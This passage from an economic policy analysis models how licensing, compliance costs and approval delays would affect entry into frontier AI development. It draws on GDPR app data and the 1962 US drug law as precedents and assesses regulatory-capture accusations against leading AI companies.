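V / (N + 1)², where V = M² / b.

V measures the size of the market. A monopolist would earn a quarter of V, while two competing companies would each earn a ninth. Earnings per company fall quickly as others enter because each newcomer takes customers and lowers the price.

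Companies enter as long as these earnings are at least F. The number of companies is therefore the largest whole number that satisfies

N ≤ √(V / F) − 1.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), a paper on automation, uses the same rule: entry stops when every company in the market prefers to stay and one more would not recover its fixed cost. The number of companies depends only on the ratio of the market's size (V) to the fixed cost (F), so it stays the same if both double.

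The model assumes that the companies are equal, all know V, decide at the same time whether to enter, and stay out if they expect a loss. It also assumes fairly mild price competition. If companies undercut each other until the price only covered running costs, none could recover F, and only one would enter. Polo finds that in a wide range of other models, too, earnings per company fall as the number of companies rises, so the direction of the results below is more reliable than the exact numbers.

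### An example with five companies

Let V be $400 billion and the fixed cost F be $10 billion. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for the AI industry. With five companies, each earns $400 billion/36, or $11.1 billion, which covers its fixed cost. With six, each would earn only $8.2 billion, so the sixth stays out.

| Case (billions of dollars) | V | F | What a fifth company would earn before F | Companies that enter |
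|---|---|---|---|---|
| No license | 400 | 10 | 11.1 | 5 |
| A license costs 0.1 | 400 | 10.1 | 11.1 | 5 |
| F rises to 15 | 400 | 15 | 11.1 | 4 |
| F rises to 20 | 400 | 20 | 11.1 | 3 |
| Waiting for approval removes a quarter of V | 300 | 10 | 8.3 | 4 |
| The fifth company has a one-in-five risk of refusal | 400 | 10 | 8.9 on average | 4 |

A license that costs $100 million does not change the number of companies in this example. It would do so only if the fifth company were already close to breaking even. Five companies enter whenever the cost of entry, F, is between about $8.2 billion and $11.1 billion. If F is equally likely to be anywhere in that range, adding $100 million removes a company only about 3 percent of the time.

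Delay and refusal do more damage because they reduce everything the company earns. The fifth company expects to earn 11.1 from an investment of 10, so it would stay out if delay cost it more than a tenth of its earnings or if the risk of refusal were above 10 percent.

The refusal case assumes that the agency refuses the license after training. If the agency decided before the training run, the same risk of refusal would hardly deter the company, because a refused company would keep most of its $10 billion.

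The case also assumes that only the newcomer might be refused a license. If all five firms independently faced the same risk, each would expect to earn about 13.0, because those that got a license would probably have fewer rivals. All five would still enter, although on average only four would get a license.

A wait costs a company more when its model loses its appeal quickly. In *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026), a company's market share depends on its price and on its model's capability raised to a power, θ. Suppose θ is 3 and five companies charge the same price. If one falls 10 percent behind the others in capability, its share drops from 20 percent to about 15 percent, so it loses nearly a quarter of its customers.

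Waiting also gives business customers more time to get used to an incumbent's model. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can keep customers from switching if what they have learned doesn't carry over to a rival's model.

### Companies that never enter

Suppose five companies are already in the market when a new law raises F from 10 to 20. All five stay, even though the table shows only three at that cost, because they have already spent their 10 and cannot get it back, and each still earns 11.1 after running costs. If one later fails, nobody replaces it, because a newcomer would have to pay 20 to earn 11.1. New companies enter only if the number falls to two.

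The first effect of a license would be to keep some companies from entering. Comparing the number of developers just before and just after the law would not show this effect. Some of these companies might never be formed, because their founders could not raise the money.

Frontier AI developers pay part of the fixed cost again for each new model. If every model needs its own license, licensing raises the cost of staying at the frontier as well as the cost of entering, and an incumbent can leave by not training a successor to its current model. A license that covers the company rather than each model would be less likely to cause this kind of exit.

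Rising costs can push a developer out of the market even when no license is required. In March 2024, Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of Inflection, one of the few companies that had trained a very large model by then, and paid it $650 million in a licensing deal. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) think the growing cost of competing played an important role in this deal and in similar deals involving Adept and Character.ai.

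### Is frontier AI a natural monopoly?

In a natural monopoly, one company can supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more could. Vipra and Korinek (2023) argue in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* that frontier AI tends toward this structure. They note that training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, while answering one more question costs very little, so the average cost falls as a company gains customers. Shortages of chips, data and experienced researchers make entry harder still. They expected very few leaders, with intense competition among the companies behind them.

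But several companies can share a market that one could supply more cheaply. In the example, five companies enter, even though a single company would save $40 billion in duplicated fixed costs. Only one would enter if F were above $44.4 billion, the amount each of two companies would earn before paying it.

Because of this duplication, having fewer companies is also not always worse for the economy. According to Polo's survey, free entry can bring in too many companies when they all sell the same product, because a newcomer earns money partly by taking its rivals' customers. Free entry can also bring in too few companies when their products differ.

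*AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib 2026) argues that AI's fixed costs are small relative to demand. It compares a speculative $1 billion for training GPT-5, plus perhaps $5 billion a year for running OpenAI's models, with more than $13 billion in expected revenue for 2025. This comparison understates a company's costs because it leaves out experiments, staff and the next model. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, for example, was perhaps 60 percent of its revenue. Some of that spending went to serving customers and was not a fixed cost, but the margin for a newcomer still looks much thinner than Goldstein and Salib suggest.

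Korinek and Vipra had revised their view by November 2024. Sixteen labs had models better than the original GPT-4, and competition had pushed prices down until they barely covered running costs. They still saw some pressure toward monopoly, because a market of a given size can support fewer companies as training gets more expensive. But the market was growing too, and they did not know whether it would grow faster than training costs.

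The number of companies developing language models has risen so far, from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, according to the OECD's 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets*. Over three years, the number offering the best performance at some price rose from two to eight, though each usually kept that position for only a few months. In the free-entry model, this growth means that V, or investors' expectation of V, has risen faster than F.

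Customers see some differences between models, and companies have limited computing power to run them. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* accounts for both conditions, which together let several companies keep charging more than running costs. If customers saw all models as identical and any company could serve everyone, prices close to running costs would leave room for only one company.

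Catching up is also much cheaper than leading. Goldstein and Salib report that DeepSeek trained its V3 model for just over $5 million, and that V3 was much better than GPT-4. They acknowledge that this figure leaves out the research that made the model possible. They also cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given quality halves about every eight months, so they expect any monopoly at the frontier to be short.

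Cheap entry makes room for more companies, but it also makes a license fee a larger share of the total cost. Suppose the market for slightly older models has a V of $4 billion and an F of $100 million. It supports five companies, as in the first example. A $100 million license fee would double F and reduce the number of companies to three, unless their models fall below the threshold for needing a license. The same fee had no effect on the expensive market.

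### Spending that rises with rivalry

The free-entry model takes the entry cost F as given. A license fee fits that assumption well, but training spending fits it less well, because companies can choose to spend more to get ahead of their rivals. The economist John Sutton studied industries in which companies raise their own costs this way, through research or advertising. His theory explains why some markets keep only a few large companies however much the market grows.

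Polo illustrates the idea with a contest for customers. Suppose n companies divide a market worth W before fixed costs, and each company's share depends on its spending raised to a power, γ. A higher γ means that customers respond more strongly to differences in spending. If the companies are equal, each spends

γW(n − 1) / n².

Polo's example is about advertising, but training works similarly if customers switch to the best model. Suppose γ is 1.25 and the market is worth $100 billion. With four companies, each earns $25 billion and spends $23.4 billion on training, leaving $1.6 billion for other fixed costs, including a license. With five, each earns $20 billion and spends all of it on training. If the market grew tenfold, earnings and spending would both grow tenfold, so a fifth company would still have nothing left for its other costs. When γ is above 1, the number of companies can never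 exceed γ / (γ − 1), which is five here.

Spending on AI has escalated. According to the OECD, the five largest US technology companies invested $400 billion in capital in 2025 and were expected to invest $660 billion in 2026. Sutton's theory seems to describe the leading companies better than those behind them. The leading group has grown only from one or two companies in 2023 to three in 2026, even though revenue has increased enormously. The cheaper market behind them has attracted many more companies, as the free-entry model predicts.

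If competition between the leading companies largely determines how many there are, a license fee would have little effect on that number. Limits on training, such as the ban on large jumps in compute that Anderljung and colleagues suggested, could matter more. If such a rule made it harder to win customers by outspending rivals, it could leave room for another company near the lead, as long as the rule did not hold back entrants more than incumbents.

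### Investors who accept losses

Frontier developers can enter the market and stay in it even when they do not cover their costs. Goldstein and Salib think the developers' losses probably come from heavy investment in research and growth rather than from past models that failed to pay off. Investors are betting on a much larger future market.

Suppose a company expects to recover only $5 billion of its $10 billion fixed cost, but its investors see a 5 percent chance that it will become worth another $200 billion. Its expected return is $15 billion, so a $100 million fee would not stop it from entering. But if delay cuts the chance of success to 2 percent, the expected return falls to $9 billion, and the company stays out. Having patient investors therefore protects a company much better against fees than against delay.

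Some backers can also earn money from other parts of their business. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (Kshirsagar and Chen, 2026) describes coalitions between cloud companies and developers, such as Amazon with Anthropic and Microsoft with OpenAI. A cloud company might support a developer partly to sell more computing power. Meta could give away its Llama models because it makes its money from advertising. Such companies might pay for a license that model sales alone would not justify, which would be harder for an independent entrant.

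Korinek and Vipra warn that AI could follow earlier digital platforms, where many companies lost money for years before the market narrowed to one or a few. In that case, some of the companies a license kept out would have failed anyway, so the license would reduce the long-run number of developers by less than it reduced the number of entrants. But it might also keep out a company that would have survived.

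### Licenses that raise demand

Licensing could increase the number of developers if it made customers more willing to buy AI. The OECD warns that worries about safety, cybersecurity and reliability could slow adoption. A hospital or bank that trusted the agency's tests might buy more from licensed developers, and those purchases would raise V.

V would have to increase a lot to offset a big rise in F. Five companies can stay in the market only if V is at least 36 times F. If licensing raised F from 10 to 15, V would have to rise by 35 percent, from 400 to 540, to keep all five. If licensing added a fee of only 0.1 to F, a 24 percent rise in V would be enough to bring in a sixth company.

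A new company might gain more from a license than the incumbents would, because customers who had never heard of it could rely on the agency's approval. But the OECD points out that security worries could favor large companies that sell AI and cybersecurity together. A license would help the new company only if customers trusted the agency's approval enough to buy AI from a company that doesn't also sell cybersecurity.

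## What compliance, audits and waiting cost a developer

Meeting the conditions of a frontier license would probably cost a developer $40 million to $300 million a year. That is less than 1 percent of what OpenAI spent in 2025, but 6 to 48 percent of what Z.ai was spending. A long wait for permission could cost even more, because a new model has only a few months to earn money before a better one replaces it.

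Tighter rules on smartphone apps and on medicines each preceded a large drop in new products. The case of medicines is the better guide to frontier AI.

### What a frontier model costs to build

The cost of a frontier training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI data in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). The paper puts the cost of training programs for 2026 models in the hundreds of millions of dollars, and cites projections of $1 billion to $3 billion per model by late 2027. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives much lower figures for older models, $2.1 million for GPT-3 and $41 million for GPT-4. Vipra and Korinek's higher figure for GPT-4, more than $100 million, probably covers more than the final run.

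The final training run is a small part of a leading developer's budget. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on computing for research and training. In the first nine months of 2026, its computing and infrastructure alone cost $18.8 billion, up from $4.4 billion a year earlier, according to the research firm Sacra.

OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 and took in $13 billion in revenue (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). About $19 billion of the spending went to research and development, according to the Chinese news service Cailian Press (2026). The company is on track to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). Its long-term computing plan grew from $600 billion in February to $856 billion in July (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI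 said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*).

Investors have been willing to pay these costs. OpenAI raised $122 billion in a single round in 2026, according to Cailian Press, and Anthropic raised $65 billion (Buntz, 2026, *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development*). Mowshowitz (2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*) calculates that Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised.

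Smaller developers spend and earn much less. Of two Chinese developers, Z.ai spent $312 million and earned $27 million in the first half of 2025, and MiniMax spent $314 million and earned $53 million in nine months. Both companies went public in January 2026, so they may be spending more now.

### What a license would add

The following budget is for a company that trains one $1 billion model a year. The staffing and equipment figures are assumptions, not published estimates, and each person costs $500,000 a year.

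| Item | Low (millions) | High (millions) | Assumption | Fixed cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluations | $10 | $60 | 15 to 60 specialists, plus computing worth 0.25 to 3 percent of the training run | Mostly |
| Outside audit | $5 | $20 | 10 to 40 auditors for a year | Mostly |
| Compliance staff and lawyers | $5 | $20 | 10 to 40 people | Yes |
| Protecting the weights from theft | $20 | $200 | 20 to 100 engineers, plus $10 million to $150 million for equipment and slower research | Mostly |
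| Total | $40 | $300 | | |

Under the high estimate, a developer would need 240 people, fewer than the nearly 350 who worked on AI governance at Microsoft in 2023. A careful developer would do some of this work even if no license were required, so the added cost of licensing is lower than the estimate.

Nearly all of these costs are fixed. A company with few customers needs about as many lawyers and evaluators as one with many, so the burden depends mostly on the size of its budget:

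| Company | Yearly spending | Low estimate as a share | High estimate as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $34 billion | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $9.7 billion | 0.4% | 3% |
| Z.ai, at its rate in early 2025 | $0.62 billion | 6% | 48% |
| MiniMax, at its rate in 2025 | $0.42 billion | 10% | 72% |

A company just above the licensing threshold could have an even harder time. In early 2025, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* put the cost of a training run of 10^26 FLOP at around $100 million. On the assumptions above, the license would cost between 40 percent and nearly three times that amount. By contrast, all five companies in the free-entry example would stay in the market if the license added $300 million to the $10 billion fixed cost.

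An outside audit is expensive partly because auditors need so much access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that they use non-public information to test the developer's systems, examine its practices and verify its safety claims. The developer's own engineers would have to spend time helping them. The paper also counts a company that significantly extends someone else's model as a frontier developer, so a company that saved money on training could still face a full audit.

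Published cost estimates for the EU AI Act are much lower, but they concern ordinary AI products. In 2021, the European Commission estimated that assessing a system takes up to two and a half days, according to *AIReg-Bench* (2025). The same paper reports that Haataja and Bryson put the cost that year at €7,500 per system, while Laurer and colleagues put it at 17 percent of a project's total cost at most. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates of up to €400,000 for some systems and models. The 2021 estimates predate the draft law's rules for general-purpose models.

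The estimate for a $1 billion training run depends heavily on whether one carries over the percentage or the fixed sum. The fixed sum of €400,000 is less than a tenth of 1 percent of the run's cost, while 17 percent is $170 million. The $170 million is in the middle of the $40 million to $300 million range, but this is partly a coincidence, since the 17 percent comes from much smaller projects.

The US state laws should also cost far less than a license. The $5 million to $20 million for compliance staff and lawyers is a reasonable guess at what the disclosure laws in California and New York will cost each company they cover. Illinois will add the cost of an audit from 2028.

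### Security could be the largest item

A RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defines five levels of security against theft. Level 1 is meant to stop amateurs, level 3 to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and level 5 to stop the most determined operations of the most capable governments. The report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack a developer, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, whose head co-wrote the report. A small developer has to defend against most of the same attacks as a large one.

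The low figure in the budget might pay for something like security level 3, and the high one for an attempt at level 4. Level 5 has no meaningful price for a single company. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national effort to reach it.

Companies might not buy enough security on their own. RAND reviewed security rules in the nuclear, chemical and health care industries, among others, and found that overseers had created them because they believed market forces would not produce enough security. If the same is true of AI, much of what developers spend on security would be a cost added by the license.

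### What 30, 45 or 90 days cost

Suppose Newco, the hypothetical entrant, finishes a model that will sell for T days before a rival's model replaces it. If sales are even over that period, a wait of w days loses a share w/T of them. If customers care most about having the newest model, sales start high and fall steadily to zero, and the loss is

1 − (1 − w/T)².

The same formula applies if sales start at zero and grow steadily until the rival arrives. The table uses a T of 180 days. The last column shows what Newco would spend while it waits if its running costs matched Z.ai's in early 2025.

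| Wait | Sales lost if sales are even | Sales lost if sales fall steadily | Running costs during the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 17% | 31% | $52 million |
| 45 days | 25% | 44% | $78 million |
| 90 days | 50% | 75% | $155 million |

A developer with a lead of only four months would lose at least three-quarters of the sales from that lead if it had to wait 90 days. The financing cost is much smaller. If investors want a return of 15 percent a year, leaving a $1 billion model idle for 90 days costs $37 million.

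An incumbent may lose far more money, even with older models to sell. Anthropic's revenue grew 45 percent in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion. Mowshowitz considers this slow for the company and partly blames how its models compared with its rivals'. If a wait had delayed all growth by the same number of days, revenue for the quarter would have been lower by $2.0 billion with a 30-day wait, $2.8 billion with 45 days and $5.2 billion with 90.

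These figures are upper limits, since some of the growth did not come from new models, and fewer sales would also have meant lower computing costs. But even a tenth of the 90-day loss is more than the high estimate of a year's compliance costs.

A developer can reduce the cost of waiting by using the time to test its model or start work on the next one. If it would have tested the model for 30 days anyway, a 45-day waiting period adds only 15 days. If every developer has to wait equally long, the rival's model arrives later too, so Newco keeps most of its selling time. But Newco still has to pay its staff and computing bills before it has any revenue.

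### New apps after the EU's privacy law

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) examines what happened to apps after the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, took effect in May 2018. It tracks 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. New apps often appeared in the data months late, which would have understated how many had launched recently, so the paper compares groups of apps at the same age.

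About a third of available apps disappeared around the time the law took effect, but they accounted for only about 3 percent of all usage. The number of new apps then fell by 47 percent. This was a bigger loss, because the number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations also fell, by 40 percent. Developers apparently could not tell in advance which apps would succeed, so the law kept out many future successes along with the failures.

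A survey of 650 German developers supports the idea that the law was responsible. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch a finished app.

The study's main weakness is that it has no control group, because developers outside the EU also had to follow the law if they had European users. In the year after it took effect, 42 percent of apps from EU developers disappeared, compared with 38 to 50 percent in six countries elsewhere. Either the law affected the whole world or something else removed many of the apps.

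Google's own removals may explain the exits, since it was clearing outdated and low-quality apps from its store at around that time, and the total number of apps in Apple's store barely changed when the law took effect. Janßen and colleagues reply that Google's privacy-related removals came too early or too late to explain the exits, and that apps requesting sensitive data were about twice as likely to leave quickly. Their result for new apps is more convincing, because entry fell by about half in Apple's store too.

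Even if the law caused the whole drop, the drop is weak evidence about companies that spend billions. Many apps earn almost nothing, so paying a lawyer for a few days can make one unprofitable, while a frontier developer can absorb millions in fees. The privacy law also cut revenue directly by restricting targeted advertising, which a license would not do. The difficulty of predicting success may apply better to AI. If investors cannot tell which AI startup will reach the frontier, rules that stop the weakest-looking ones will sometimes stop a future leader.

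### New drugs after 1962

US drug companies are a closer comparison, because they need permission to sell and risk large sums on each product. The 1938 drug law required a safety review, but approval was automatic if the government missed its 60-day deadline. Companies were introducing more than 50 new drugs a year by the end of the 1950s.

In 1962, Congress also required proof that a drug works, gave officials control over human trials and effectively ended automatic approval. The average review grew from seven months to 27 by the late 1960s. Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* (1977), show what happened to the industry:

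| | 1957–61 | 1962–66 | 1967–71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs | 233 | 93 | 76 |
| Companies that introduced at least one | 51 | 34 | 23 |
| Share of new-drug sales held by the four largest drug companies | 24% | 25% | 49% |

The number of companies with a new drug fell from 51 to 23 partly because there were fewer new drugs. That explains less of the change in the last row, where the four largest companies doubled their share of new-drug sales, although their share of all drug sales stayed at about 26 percent.

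How much of this the law caused is disputed. In the best-known estimate, the economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the law halved the number of new drugs a year and doubled the cost of developing one, according to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976). He used data from 1948 to 1962 to predict how many drugs companies would have introduced without the law, basing the prediction mainly on the demand for medicine. He attributed the whole shortfall from that prediction to the law.

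Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), object that other causes could explain part of the shortfall. Companies might already have found the easier drugs. The thalidomide disaster, in which a sedative caused severe birth defects, could have made doctors and companies more cautious without any new law. Better science had also made safety testing more expensive.

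One study compared the United States with Britain to separate the effect of US drug regulation from other causes. Britain had the same science and the same thalidomide scare, but milder rules until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. The study estimated that US regulation alone multiplied the cost of a new drug by 1.8 to 2.3.

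That range supports Peltzman on cost, though not his claim that the law explains the whole decline. The range may even be too low, because Britain tightened its rules somewhat in 1963 and British companies also developed drugs for the US market. But the British baseline covers only two years before the US law changed.

Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, also used Britain as a control and found that US regulation severely reduced the research productivity of smaller companies. The largest companies apparently benefited overall, because they gained more sales from reduced competition than they lost in productivity. This pattern is a concern for AI, where most compliance costs are fixed.

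Some drug companies avoided the delay by selling abroad. In the early 1960s, about a tenth of the American-discovered drugs introduced in Britain reached British patients first or never reached Americans. By 1972–74, the share was almost two-thirds. An AI developer could do the same, so a strict US license might reduce the number of companies selling frontier models in the United States by more than it reduced the number worldwide.

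Loosening the rules seems to help new companies enter a market. After Congress made generic drugs easier to approve in 2017, many more manufacturers entered and prices fell, as Mulligan (2021) reports in *Peltzman Revisited*. A generic drug copies an existing one, so this evidence is most relevant to AI companies trying to catch up with the leaders.

A frontier license might do less damage than the 1962 law, because tests of an AI model can take weeks while drug trials take years. But patents protect a new drug from copies for years, while an AI model can lose its lead in months, so each month of delay costs an AI company a larger share of its sales than it costs a drug company. The effect would also be harder to measure. With only five to seven frontier developers, either the license or ordinary business failure could explain the loss of one or two.

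## Whether established companies could use licensing to keep out rivals

Established companies could use licensing to keep out rivals if they helped write vague safety standards and then advised the agency that applied them. Since 2023, critics have accused OpenAI, Anthropic and others of wanting this. The companies' conduct only weakly supports the accusation. They disagreed about licensing in 2023, most of them resisted new rules in 2025, and by late 2026 several were asking for strict limits.

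The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. Regulatory capture can make rules too weak as well as too strict. It hurts entrants when the agency is strict with them and lenient with incumbents, but an agency that was lenient with every developer would not keep anyone out.

### The argument in four steps

Each step from the companies' influence to their rivals' exclusion needs its own evidence:

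| Step | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Incumbents advise on the standards | Records of who drafted the standards and whose advice the agency followed |
| The standards fit what incumbents already do | Requirements that rule out a cheaper or different method that is just as safe |
| Rivals face higher costs | Fees, delays or refusals that burden entrants more than incumbents |
| The agency comes to depend on incumbents' expertise | Decisions that rest on tests or knowledge that only incumbents have |

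Most compliance costs are fixed, so they would weigh more on a small company even if no established company had influenced the rules. Higher costs for rivals therefore do not by themselves show that established companies captured the agency. The drug law of 1962 apparently left the largest companies better off, but that does not show that they designed it. Proof that nobody captured the agency would likewise not show that licensing was harmless to entrants.

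### What the critics of 2023 argued

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023), a reply to Anderljung and colleagues, is one of the fullest arguments against licensing. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, calls licensing a "potent centralization force" because an entrant would need permission to develop a model as good as the best existing one. He argues that a licensing board with that power might become the most powerful group in the world, so companies would have a strong reason to try to control it.

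Howard worries even more about who can use the full model. The public would get a restricted service, while employees of a few companies could study the weights, retrain the model and use it to build a better one, which would widen their lead. He thinks society could tolerate some regulatory capture if AI turns out to be only moderately powerful, but he objects to licensing a technology powerful enough to let its owners dominate everyone else. He would instead regulate risky uses of AI and require disclosure.

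Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, regard lobbying for licenses as itself a form of capture. They predict that licensed companies would also gain influence over later policy by dismissing critics as outsiders who do not understand the technology. They also object to everyone relying on the same few models. A security flaw in one model could affect thousands of apps, and a job applicant rejected by a hiring model might be turned down by every employer that used it.

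Their argument assumes that only a handful of companies would get licenses, which is not certain under a standards-based license.

Both works also argue that governments could not enforce a license. Howard expects people to pool computers over the internet, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect training costs to fall until there are too many developers to police. A license that is hard to enforce could still protect incumbents if honest companies obeyed it and others did not, although one that everybody ignored would keep nobody out. A startup that sells to banks cannot hide its model the way a criminal group can, so in that case licensing would remove lawful competitors but not the most dangerous developers.

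Other critics questioned the companies' motives. The day after Sam Altman proposed a licensing agency, Alex Ratner, who runs the AI company Snorkel, called the argument "self-serving", according to BigDATAwire's *Altman's Suggestion for AI Licenses Draws Mixed Response* (2023). Ratner thought early regulation would lock in the lead of a few large companies. In October 2023 Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source AI. That month Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis of attempting regulatory capture.

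These critics had interests of their own. Ratner ran a smaller AI company, Ng invested in startups, and LeCun's employer was releasing open-weight models that a licensing requirement might have stopped.

### How strong the evidence is

Plenty of evidence shows that incumbents advise on the standards. Howard points out that many of the people who wrote *Frontier AI Regulation* had ties to OpenAI, Google or groups funded by those companies' investors. Microsoft has offered to help a government set its licensing threshold. But some of this involvement is unavoidable, because few people outside the companies have trained a frontier model.

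There is less evidence that licensing standards would match what established companies already do. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues observe in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that Anthropic's voluntary safety policy of 2023 could easily turn into a licensing system. The policy made release depend on tests for catastrophic misuse and suggested outside checks for more dangerous models. If a license had copied the policy, Anthropic would already have been doing much of what it required. That would have given Anthropic an advantage, but an unfair one only if the agency had refused to accept other methods that were equally safe.

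An agency might copy such policies because it had nothing better. Car crash tests imitate common accidents, but general-purpose models have so many uses that regulators cannot easily design a comparable test. Guha and colleagues also doubt that the government could hire and keep enough technical staff to define the criteria and review applications. Howard concludes that officials who do not understand AI will defer to the industry. He quotes Marietje Schaake of Stanford, who compares this to letting banks decide for themselves how to prevent money laundering.

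Licensing could also make the dependence worse, because if only licensed companies had frontier models, fewer academics and rival engineers would know enough to contradict them. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather have academics, companies and nonprofits all develop and test leading models.

Guha and colleagues consider licensing "particularly susceptible to capture", but their evidence comes mostly from other fields. They cite research linking lobbying by physicians to a higher chance that a state will license health care occupations. This is a correlation, and it may not apply to AI, since a state may have thousands of physicians but no frontier developer. They also cite studies in which licensing improved the quality of health care, so a license can be useful even if an interest group supported it.

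The evidence is strongest for advice and for higher costs, which small developers' spending figures support. The United States has never had an AI licensing agency, so nobody can observe how one would behave.

### The charges against Anthropic

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". According to Pietsch's *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025), he blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was harming startups. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas.

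In March 2026, Sacks was more specific. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative campaign site, quotes him as saying that Anthropic wanted companies to need Washington's permission to release models or sell AI chips. He allowed that Anthropic's motives might be ideological, but called the result capture "regardless", because it would create "moats that new entrants will not be able to overcome". This is a better argument than the one about fear-mongering because it depends on the rules' effects, not on anyone's motives.

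By August, David Sacks was calling the idea "a DMV for AI", after the offices that license American drivers, and predicting long queues of models waiting for approval, according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*. Such queues would seriously threaten entrants. But his criticism applies more to a deployment license than to the framework Anthropic published in June, which would usually let a company release its first model without waiting for an agency.

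Sacks also accused Anthropic of trying to suppress open-weight competitors. In *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026), he objects to describing Chinese open-weight models as products of intellectual property theft. He says that description would scare American developers away from the models, and names Thinking Machines and Cursor as companies that had built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Restricting these models could hurt entrants even without a licensing law, by taking away a cheap starting point.

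Other critics inferred a motive from Anthropic's finances. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argues that the company needs AI to remain an "effective oligopoly" unless its revenue keeps accelerating. That would give Anthropic a reason to want fewer rivals, but almost every company has a reason to want that. The investor Gavin Baker said he had heard secondhand that Amodei thought Anthropic might someday be the only private company in the world. Anthropic denied it, and hearsay is poor evidence of a lobbying strategy.

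Some supporters of regulation share this suspicion. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks having no rules would be foolish but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to write them.

### Four replies

Amodei's main reply is that his proposals exempt small companies. In a post that August, he wrote that Anthropic tries to slow down frontier companies while "advantaging" smaller ones. The post, as archived by the newsletter The Code, cites SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047 as measures written to exempt companies below certain levels of revenue or training spending. Such exemptions answer the charge that licensing would crush ordinary startups, but they offer less protection to a company trying to reach the frontier, which may have to spend enough to lose the exemption. Lawfare describes Amodei as concerned about smaller companies that are not operating at the frontier, which are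 not the rivals Anthropic would most want to stop.

A licensing requirement could apply only to incumbents. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham proposed something close to this in July 2023, according to Guha and colleagues. Their bill would have required a license only from "dominant" platforms, including some generative AI companies, above certain thresholds for monthly users and sales. Such a rule could hardly protect incumbents from new companies. The objection is that it would miss some dangerous models, since OpenAI was fairly obscure before it released ChatGPT.

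A second reply is that a public body would set the standards. This helps only if the body has its own experts and funding. Under the conflict-of-interest rules in Blumenthal and Hawley's framework and in Warner's July bill, officials who know of no test except an established company's could still adopt it. Publishing draft standards and paying outside researchers to challenge them would do more to prevent this.

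Court review is the third protection. A judge could overturn an agency's refusal to grant a license if the agency had ignored its own standards or treated two similar models differently. But a new entrant may not be able to wait for a lawsuit to finish. Courts would also be unlikely to strike down a standard that looked reasonable but favored the companies that had suggested it.

Finally, a selfish motive does not refute a proposal. A company may profit from a rule that the public also needs, as a seat belt maker profits from a law requiring seat belts. If motive settled the matter, it would count against the critics too. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) raises the question of hypocrisy for both sides, because Sacks and others on the White House team came from wealthy parts of the technology industry. Motive does matter when the company supplies the evidence. If an incumbent says that only its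 own kind of security is adequate, the agency should get another opinion from outside the company.

Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, adds that regulated industries can remain competitive. San Francisco, for example, has more than 3,000 restaurants even though large chains can follow food-safety rules more easily. The comparison is reassuring about regulation in general, but not about frontier AI. The city could lose a hundred restaurants with little effect on diners, whereas there are so few frontier developers that losing two could reduce their number by a third.

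### What the companies supported

If capture were the goal, the companies with most to gain should have pushed for licensing whenever it could have kept rivals out. Their positions changed much more than that:

| Company | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A licensing agency, or registration | Against approval before release | An international body to certify companies, then shared limits on capability |
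| Microsoft | Licenses for powerful models and some data centers | A ban on state AI laws | Limits on frontier AI |
| Google | Regulation, but no new AI agency | A ban on state AI laws | A standards body, voluntary at first |
| Meta | Open release of its models | A ban on state AI laws | Not among the companies calling for limits in December |
| Anthropic | Mandatory testing before release | State disclosure rules | Government power to block releases |

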